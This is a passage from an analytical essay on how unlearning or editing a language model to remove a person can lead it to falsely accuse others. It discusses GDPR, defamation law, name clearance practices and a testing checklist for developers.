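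The other complaint concerns a far worse error about Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record. The Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* (2025) reports that when he asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The answer mixed these false claims with correct details, including his home town and number of children, which made him identifiable and probably made the answer more believable.

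On his behalf, noyb (2025) complained to the Norwegian authority on 20 March 2025 that OpenAI had violated Article 5(1)(d). ChatGPT could by then search the web and no longer repeated the story, but noyb argued that the false data might still be in the model. A noyb lawyer said OpenAI's "tiny disclaimer" was clearly insufficient, in remarks reprinted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The Munich court reached a similar conclusion about Google a year later.

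Ireland is now in charge of this complaint too. OpenAI had moved its European service to an Irish company in February 2024, seemingly to reduce friction with regulators, according to ITPro's *OpenAI’s Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny*. noyb's case page still listed the complaint as pending on 24 November 2026, 20 months after filing, and its latest entry was from June 2025. The Munich publishers, by comparison, had a court order less than four months after their warning letter. Someone in B's position who needs help quickly should probably go to court as well as to a regulator.

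In the Holmen case, noyb asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune the model so that it no longer gives inaccurate results. Fine-tuning alters the weights, so correcting a false statement about Holmen this way could damage what the model has learned about other people. An order that also required testing the model's answers about his relatives and people with similar names would reduce that risk.

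A decision by the European Data Protection Board may make it harder for authorities to dismiss complaints of this kind. McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB Decision Opens Floodgates to Activist Driven Complaints* (2026) explains that in July 2026 the Board overturned the Belgian authority's dismissal of a complaint about cookie banners. The authority had dismissed the complaint because noyb, rather than the person it represented, was clearly the driving force behind it.

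### Whether a model's weights contain personal data

If a model's weights contain personal data, A and B can in principle demand a change to the model itself. Otherwise, they can object only to what goes into the model and what comes out of it, and a company could comply by adding a filter. In Bogen and colleagues' terms, the dispute is partly about whether the law requires removal or only suppression.

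Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a 2024 discussion paper that language models contain no personal data, because training breaks text into tokens and turns it into numerical relationships between them, which leaves no entry about A that anyone could read or delete. The experiments on editing support part of this argument. Facts about different people share weights, so an order to "delete the data about A" from the weights has no exact technical meaning. The authority still expects companies to respect people's rights over the output.

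The opposing argument is that how information is stored does not matter if somebody can extract it with reasonable effort. A hospital's compressed patient list contains no readable names either, but it is still personal data. In the experiment by Jang and colleagues, the original model reproduced a real blogger's "About me" page word for word. The European Data Protection Board took a similar approach in Opinion 28/2024. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting those data, or of obtaining them through queries, even by accident, is insignificant. Authorities have to assess this for each model. If a company trained a model unlawfully, authorities may order the company to delete the training data or, in serious cases, the model.

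In LG München I (2025), a copyright case, a different chamber of the Munich court held that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics and that this counted as reproducing them. An appeal is pending. The ruling supports the argument only by analogy, because copyright law covers the copying of works and data protection law covers information that relates to a person.

The second argument is more convincing for facts that a model reliably repeats. It is weaker for Holmen, because presumably no training document contained the story about his sons, and the model composed it when he asked. If a developer suppresses A's name and accidentally shifts an accusation to B, the case is similar to Holmen's.

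The case is different when the developer deliberately chooses B as the substitute, writes a training example in which B committed the fraud, and trains the model until an ordinary question brings up B's name. Under the Board's test, this would be one of the clearest cases of personal data in a model. B may not even need to prove that the weights contain personal data, because the training file contains B's name and a false accusation, and the accuracy principle applies to that file directly.

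### From a search summary to a chatbot

Most of the Munich court's reasons apply at least as strongly to a chatbot, which also answers in its own words and often shows no links. One reason is harder to apply, because the judges thought Google could check an Overview against its sources, and a chatbot that answers from its weights has no list of sources. A developer might argue that this makes checking impossible. The court could reply that, without sources, the developer has even less reason to attribute the answer to someone else.

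A court in Hamburg had already held the operator of a chatbot's account responsible for a false claim. In LG Hamburg (2025), the campaign group Campact objected to a post on X in which the chatbot Grok said that a large share of Campact's money came from the federal government. The court ruled that the operator had adopted the statement as its own by presenting it on the account. It added that users would give Grok's claims particular weight because Grok described its answers as based on facts. However, the decision is only three pages long, and the operator had offered no evidence that the claim was true.

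The appeal court in Hamm reached a similar result in May 2026, in a ruling that was not yet final in June. A cosmetic surgery clinic's chatbot had falsely told users that the clinic's two managing doctors held specialist titles (Eckert, *Liability for AI*, 2026). The court rejected the clinic's argument that the chatbot was a third party, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). The clinic was advertising its own services, so the case offers little guidance on false statements that harm somebody else.

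Grok's post was public, but a chatbot's answer about B may reach only one user, and B would have to discover and prove it, as in the United States. The user's question may also matter. In its song lyrics decision, the Munich court accepted that responsibility for an output can pass to a user who provokes it, but not when the prompt is simple. "Who committed the fraud?" is a simple prompt, while "Did B help with the fraud?" is more suggestive. However, Google's Overviews also answered "yes" to a suggestive query, and the court counted that against Google. The altered model that Sun and colleagues tested answered "yes" to every false claim about its targets.

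In the lyrics case, the plaintiff also complained that ChatGPT attributed altered versions of the lyrics to the wrong people or presented them under the wrong name. The court dismissed this claim, which PwC Deutschland's *LG München* (2025) describes as one over faulty attribution under the general right of personality. German courts will therefore not treat every wrong credit as a violation, though an accusation of fraud is a much stronger basis for a claim than altered lyrics.

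### Individuals and deliberate substitutes

An individual should have a stronger claim than the publishers did. German courts derive a company's right to its reputation from the constitutional protection of personality, which for individuals also rests on human dignity. An individual can also invoke the GDPR. In December 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that online platforms cannot use the exemptions for neutral hosts to avoid their duties under the GDPR (summarised in Gibson Dunn, 2026). That ruling would also make it hard for a developer to defend itself as a mere intermediary.

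But the Munich judges also said that the GDPR generally takes precedence over national law. A developer might argue that an individual has to rely on the GDPR and cannot use the German rules that helped the publishers, such as those on the burden of proof. The judges had no reason to decide this. Both publishers were also recognisable from their names in the Overviews, while a namesake may find it harder to show that readers would recognise them.

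The publishers did not have to prove that Google was at fault, so B could get an injunction whether the accusation came from an ordinary error, an accidental shift in probability or a substitute the developer had chosen. In the American suits, by contrast, fault is often the hardest thing to prove.

Damages under German tort law require at least negligence. A developer that trained its model to name B can hardly claim to have been careful about B. If it took the name from a random generator, the two sides could argue over whether it was negligent, as in the United States. The injunction would not require negligence, so the developer would have to stop the model from accusing B even if nobody there had known that B existed.

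## What developers must check before they use a substitute

English courts can award damages and an injunction against a publisher that accidentally accuses a real person. Their decisions are the closest precedent for a developer whose invented substitute shares a name with a living person, but those cases concern newspapers, so applying them to altered models is an inference. Film producers face a similar problem whenever they name a villain, and developers could check names the same way.

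### Artemus Jones and the two Harold Newsteads

The leading case is *Hulton & Co. v. Jones* (decided 1909, reported 1910). The Sunday Chronicle had printed a defamatory article about an "Artemus Jones" at a French seaside resort. The writer and the editor did not know that anyone had that name. But a real Artemus Jones had written signed articles for the same newspaper some years earlier, and people who knew him testified that they thought the story was about him. A jury awarded him £1,750, and the House of Lords upheld the award.

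Lord Loreburn, who gave the main judgment, ruled that a publisher cannot defend itself by proving it did not intend to defame the plaintiff. The outcome depends on how reasonable readers would understand the words. Nobody can sue over a character whom readers would recognise as a type, such as Dickens's hypocrite Mr Pecksniff. But if readers would assume the text is about a real person, anyone whom acquaintances would recognise in it can sue. A chatbot's answer to "Who committed the fraud?" would probably count as a statement about a real person, because that is what the user asked for.

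Lord Shaw added that the rule also protects people whom a text describes without naming them. Suppose a developer replaces A with the invented name Heinrich Pfeiffer, and the model answers that "Heinrich Pfeiffer, the firm's accountant" committed the fraud. If B is the firm's accountant, people who know B may conclude that the answer is about B and only the name is wrong. The invented name protects B only if the rest of the answer does not describe B.

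In *Newstead v London Express Newspaper Ltd*, decided in November 1939 and reported in 1940, the Daily Express had written that Harold Newstead, a 30-year-old man from Camberwell in London, had gone to prison for bigamy. This was true of a barman but false of a hairdresser of the same name and about the same age in the same district. The Court of Appeal held that it was no defence that the words were true of somebody else. Lord Justice du Parcq pointed out that a precise description can keep a publisher from losing such a suit, but that care alone is no excuse. Sir Wilfred Greene thought that whoever publishes the words should bear the risk of coincidence. The Spectator (1939) complained that the law created pitfalls for honest journalists.

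The jury valued the hairdresser's damages at a farthing, a quarter of a penny. It could not agree on whether reasonable readers would have thought of him, so the trial judge entered no judgment.

An unaltered model that correctly names A as the fraudster can harm A's namesakes in the same way, and adding A's age and employer would help them. With a substitute, false details make a namesake less likely to fit the description, but true details point to people like B.

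### Offers of amends, look-alikes and fault

A government committee concluded in 1948 that the rule offended people's sense of justice when a publisher could not have known about the plaintiff. But the committee did not want to abolish the rule, because the plaintiff is equally innocent and without it would have no way to clear their name. In 1952 Parliament tried a compromise that publishers almost never used, as Mr Justice Morland recounts in the High Court's *O'Shea v. MGN Ltd and others* (2001).

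The *Defamation Act 1996* sets the current procedure in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. A publisher can make a written offer to correct the statement, apologise, and pay compensation and costs. If the claimant accepts, the suit ends, and a court sets the compensation if the two sides cannot agree. If the claimant refuses, the publisher can use the offer as a defence. Press Gazette's *Offer to make amends* (2004) describes this as a defence of last resort, because the publisher has to accept that its story was wrong.

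A publisher loses the defence if the claimant proves that the publisher knew, or had reason to believe, that the statement was false and defamatory and that readers would take it to be about the claimant. In *Milne v. Express Newspapers* (2004), the Court of Appeal held that carelessness alone is not enough. A developer that took a name from a random generator and never searched for it could therefore probably still use the defence, but probably not if it searched, found a dentist with that name in the right town and used the name anyway. Searching is still better, because a developer that finds the dentist can pick another name.

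A chatbot's developer would also find it harder than a newspaper to carry out an offer of amends. A newspaper can print its apology for roughly the same readers, but the developer may not know who received the false answer. However, since 2014 claimants in England and Wales have had to show that a statement caused, or was likely to cause, serious harm to their reputation, and this requirement might defeat a claim like the hairdresser's.

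Morland refused to extend the strict rule to look-alikes. The Sunday Mirror had printed an advertisement for a pornographic website with a photograph of a model, and a woman who looked just like the model sued. Morland reasoned that a publisher could in theory discover a namesake but not everyone who resembles a person in a photograph, so liability would restrict free expression too much.

A developer could use this argument if its image generator replaces an erased singer with an invented face that happens to resemble a real person. The argument is probably weaker now than in 2001, because face-recognition software can search for look-alikes. It would not help a developer that deliberately chose another singer's face. Morland noted that the law against malicious falsehood would protect the victim of a deliberate look-alike.

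In the United States, a namesake would have to prove at least negligence, so a record of the developer's search for the name would be useful evidence in its defence.

### How film producers clear a name

Lawyers writing in Press Gazette's *Spitting image* (2001) thought that Morland's reasoning might also apply to namesakes, and that book publishers might stop checking characters' names against telephone directories. The checks continue in film and television because insurers ask for them.

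Distributors want producers to pay for any claims over a film's content, so producers buy "errors and omissions" insurance, which covers claims such as libel, invasion of privacy and copyright infringement. In an article for the International Documentary Association, the insurance broker Winnie Wong gives the standard limits as $1 million and $3 million, with the producer paying the first $10,000. For a fiction film, insurers recommend a research report that checks the script for characters whose names resemble those of real people.

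In *The Solution Application*, the insurer QBE asks film and television producers whether they have had character names cleared and made the suggested changes. It also asks whether a living person could claim to be identifiable even if the production is presented as fiction and does not use their name. The second question covers the danger in Lord Shaw's remark. Hiscox, another insurer, expects a check of the full cast of fictional characters. Tokio Marine HCC (2023) calls the procedure a "negative check".

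WIPO's *Rights Clearance*, a guide for filmmakers from the United Nations agency for intellectual property, describes the wider process. A legal expert lists everything in the script that might infringe somebody's rights. For each item, the producer can get permission, replace it, use it differently or accept the risk. Writers should note whether each character is real, invented or a mixture. The expert updates the list when the script changes.

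One of WIPO's examples resembles a substitute in an altered model. A film based on real events includes a character with the name and appearance of someone involved, and the writers add a crime that this person did not commit. Viewers cannot tell which parts are invented, so the film may be defamatory.

If a substitute's name does not clear, a developer could replace it before training begins as easily as a screenwriter replaces a name in a script. John August originally called a company in the film *Go* "American Products". When that name did not clear, he drew up a list of alternatives, checked each one and chose "Confederated Products".

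A very common name may be safer than a rare one. Du Parcq thought a reasonable reader should know that several people in a district may share a name. If thousands of people have a name, readers can't tell which of them is meant without further details, but they can if only one person in the relevant town has it. The best names would therefore belong either to nobody or to so many people that no one stands out.

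Developers need to test the model's answers as well as clear the names. An expert can read every line of a finished film script before release, but a model writes new text for each user and may attach a cleared name to a town or profession that nobody has checked it against.

### Why an invented name is not safe by default

Suppose each invented name has a probability $q$ of belonging to a real person, and a developer uses a list of $n$ names. If the matches are independent, the probability of at least one match is

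$$P = 1-(1-q)^n$$

If the probability $q$ that a name belongs to a real person is 0.2, the chance that at least one of 20 names does, the number Liu and colleagues used, is $1-0.8^{20}$, or about 99%. On average, four of the names would belong to real people. The 0.2 is an assumption, and it may well be too low for ordinary combinations of first name and surname.

A match harms somebody only if readers would take the statement to be about that person and the statement is damaging. Suppose this is true of one match in 20. Suppose also that a search finds 90% of the names that have real namesakes, and that the developer replaces those names until it has 20 that passed. The chance that any one of the remaining names has a namesake is then $0.02/0.82$, or about 2.4%. The results for the whole list are:

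| List of 20 names | At least one real namesake | At least one person harmed |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 99% | 18% |
| After the search | 39% | 2.4% |

The search leaves a considerable chance of a match but makes harm much less likely. The risk is greatest when a developer trains the model to answer "Heinrich Pfeiffer committed the fraud" and skips the step in which Liu and colleagues swapped the names back.

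Using the same list of substitute names for every removal would limit the number of namesakes at risk. But if a real person had one of those names, the model might attribute several people's histories to that one innocent person, such as a fraud, an assault and a bankruptcy.

### Fictional leaders and a false plagiarism story

Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, used fictional people as substitutes. Their test, FictBio, contains 38 new facts, for example about who governs a country or runs a company. Eleanor Sterling is the British prime minister, and Kenji Sato is the prime minister of Japan. The team wanted people the models did not know, so that earlier knowledge about a real person would not affect the results. Using fictional people also avoids giving real people offices they never held.

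A person unknown to a model may still exist. Real people called Kenji Sato include a sociologist, a basketball coach and a baseball player, and about two million people in Japan have the surname. These matches are harmless, because hardly anyone would confuse the three men with a prime minister, and being called one is not an insult. The shared name might cause harm if the edit were about a fraud.

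The fictional biographies could also make a match with a real person more convincing. Gao's team told Google's Gemini 3 to invent the people but use real places, universities and employers, which allows questions that combine new facts with old ones. The fictional Sato, for example, studied at the University of Tokyo and served on Toyota's executive board. In a fraudster's biography, real institutions like these would narrow the description to a small group of real people.

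For two other benchmarks, the team asked Gemini to write a news report supporting each false fact, with a sensational headline and invented evidence. One edit makes T. S. Eliot the author of *The Witcher*, a fantasy series by the living Polish writer Andrzej Sapkowski. In the supporting report, Sapkowski admits to plagiarism. The confession is fictitious, and the edit did not need it, because the aim was only to change the author's name. The report had to include some explanation of why the old answer was wrong, and an accusation was a convenient one.

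The altered model may not have learned the accusation. A copy of the model answers questions with the report in its input, and the altered model is trained to imitate those answers, with the report in its own input only about a tenth of the time. Still, a developer that generates such texts automatically should check them for new claims about people, and also check the substitute's name.

Developers should also test whether an edit holds when the model reasons before answering. After edits with AlphaEdit, the 32-billion-weight Qwen3 gave the new answer to 96.5% of direct questions when it answered immediately, but to only 17.5% when it first reasoned step by step. If an edit corrected a false accusation against B, the accusation might therefore return when the model reasoned first.

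The team's own method trains the model on questions that need the new fact as an intermediate step. With reasoning, the model then gave the new answer to 98.2% of direct questions and correctly answered about 94% of questions that depended on the new fact indirectly. This is useful when the new fact is a true correction, but a model given a false substitute would also use it to answer related questions, such as where the convicted person went to university. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their models sometimes applied new facts where they did not belong.

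### The AI Act and other duties

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Since August 2025, providers of these models have generally had to document how they trained and tested a model, give information about it to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If a model poses a "systemic risk", its provider must also evaluate and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model against attacks.

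Systemic risk includes foreseeable harm to fundamental rights, but only if the harm can spread on a large scale. One false accusation against B would hardly qualify, but a system that automatically replaced thousands of removed people with other real people might come closer to qualifying.

A company that alters somebody else's model may not have these duties. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, the company generally becomes the provider of a new model only if the alteration uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The Harry Potter removal used far less, yet it led to a misattribution.

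Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025), in *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, list six ways in which unlearning might help companies comply with the EU AI Act, including improving accuracy, reducing bias and respecting copyright. The paper treats unlearning mainly as a remedy, so none of the six is a check on substitutes. But Marino and colleagues expect providers to account for any accuracy lost through unlearning.

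Accuracy is a legal requirement for "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess whether somebody is creditworthy. If a bank used an altered model for this and its output described B as a fraudster, the provider might be violating the Act. The provider could argue that the system is accurate on average, but that would not help B. The Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the high-risk rules, so a developer needs to check when they apply to its system.

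These rules and the laws on defamation and data protection mostly prohibit certain results or require reasonable care. They do not tell a developer which names to search for or which questions to ask. The duties fall into three groups:

| Status | Examples |
|---|---|
| Binding where the law applies | Take reasonable steps to keep personal data about B accurate (GDPR); document a general-purpose model's training and testing (AI Act) |
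| A court might infer it from a duty of care | Search for a substitute's name before using it; test whom the model blames once A is gone |
| Good practice | Prefer abstention; test strangers as well as people linked to A; keep a way to undo the change |

In the middle row, a court could most easily infer a duty to search for a name, since film producers have long made such searches and they cost little. Publishers have a further reason to search under English law, because they may be liable to a namesake even if they were careful.

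### A check for the fraud example

Suppose a developer has accepted A's request and wants the model to stop linking A to the fraud. A suitable check can combine film clearance with the methods from the experiments:

1. **Choose an answer that names nobody.** The model could answer that it does not know who committed the fraud. A category can also work, as when Jia's team rewarded the word "animal", but it has to include enough people. "A former employee" is vague if the firm had 5,000 staff, but it almost identifies somebody if the firm had four.
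2. **Screen any name that is still necessary.** The developer searches for it together with the town, employer and profession that the model might mention, and rejects it if it fits a real person. Replacement names go through the same search.
3. **List the people at risk.** They include B, A's sister C, the finance director, witnesses, victims and known namesakes. CLaRE could suggest other facts that the change may disturb. The developer also adds some strangers who faced similar charges, because unlearning one fact can affect others of the same kind.
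4. **Question the original model.** The developer saves the answers and the settings.
5. **Alter the model and repeat the questions.** The wording and settings stay the same, so that the two sets of answers are comparable.
6. **Record every new accusation.** This includes accusations against people who are not on the list. An open-ended comparison, like the audit by Pope and colleagues, may find changes that nobody thought to ask about.
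7. **Decide whether to release the model.** The developer holds it back if it accuses any identifiable person more often than the original did.
8. **Keep a way to undo the change.** The developer stores the original weights, or makes the change in a separate add-on that it can remove, as Gao's team did.
9. **Open a channel for complaints.** Somebody with the authority to block an answer reads the complaints, and people do not need an account with the company to send one.

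Steps 4 and 5 need several kinds of question, because each can reveal a different error:

| Kind of question | Example | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | What crime did A commit? | The conviction is still there, or A has somebody else's record |
| Reverse | Who committed the fraud? | The model blames another person |
| About a linked person | What was B's role in the case? | B's facts are missing or distorted |
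| Suggestive | Did B help A with the fraud? | The model agrees with whatever the user suggests |
| Multi-step | Where did the person convicted of the fraud work? | The substitute appears in indirect answers |
| About a namesake | Who is the dentist called A? | The model refuses to answer, or gives the dentist A's record |

Some questions should name both A and B, because edits do more damage to facts about other people when the prompt names the edited person. The developer should also test the model with and without step-by-step reasoning, and repeat a question after a refusal.

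One answer per question is not enough, because a model's answers to the same question vary. If the model accuses B in 1% of its answers, 100 answers have a 63% chance of including at least one accusation, and 300 answers have a 95% chance. An increase in accusations from 6% to 60% is obvious even in a small test, but detecting an increase from 6% to 10% reliably takes about 700 answers from each model.

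A second language model can pick out the answers that accuse somebody. A person should then compare the accusations with court records or another reliable source, because the second model may have learned the same falsehoods.

If the original model already blames B in 6 answers out of 100, the developer should not treat that rate as acceptable. The GDPR's accuracy principle covers the old error as well as any new one from the substitute, so the developer should fix both or filter out the accusation before release.

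Undoing a change harms A, because the original weights still link A to the fraud. If B complains and the developer restores those weights, the developer needs a temporary filter to block answers that connect A with the fraud. The filter should end the answer openly instead of silently requesting another one from the model.

### Cost, gaps and privacy

In this check, human review costs far more than generating the answers. If both models answer each of 100 questions 300 times, the check produces 60,000 answers. At 200 tokens per answer, that is 12 million tokens, which would cost $12 at $1 per million. If 1% of the answers contain a possible accusation and each takes a minute to verify, the review takes ten hours.

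That would be a heavy burden for a company with thousands of requests. But many of the 600 suspicious answers will repeat the same claim about the same person, so the reviewer can check each claim once. The company can also save the full check for crimes, professional misconduct and other damaging subjects, and use a shorter one when it removes a date of birth. A company that still finds this too expensive can avoid substitute names. It would then not need the name search, but it would still need the reverse questions.

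The check will also miss people. The developer may not know that A has a half-brother, and no search will find everyone who has an invented name. A model can answer a thousand questions correctly and then make an accusation in the next answer. The developer therefore should not present a passed test as proof that the model is safe, and should use complaints to add names and questions to the next test. Even an incomplete check could have caught a model that blames B in 60 answers out of 100.

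The privacy objection is harder to answer, because to repeat the test after the next update, the company has to keep A's name, the conviction it promised to remove, and a list of A's relatives and colleagues. If this file leaked, it could do A more harm than the model did. The GDPR also restricts the use of data about criminal convictions, so a company cannot assume that a good purpose makes the file lawful. Replacing the names with codes would help only partly, since the test questions have to contain the real names.

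The company can reduce the danger by keeping the file out of its training data, giving very few people access and deleting the models' answers once it has counted the accusations. It should also set a date for deleting the questions. Once they are deleted, it can no longer test the same removal, so A should be able to choose between earlier deletion and continued testing. B's interests may justify keeping some evidence longer, for example while a complaint is pending.

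Even without a leak, the model's behaviour can disclose that A made a request. Marino and colleagues warn that excessive forgetting can reveal that somebody was in the training data, and that removing some records can expose information about people whose records remain. If a model answers questions about every defendant in a trial except A, users can guess that A made a request. Declining to answer questions about any of the defendants would hide the request better, but it would also withhold true information about people who did not ask for a change, including anyone the court acquitted.
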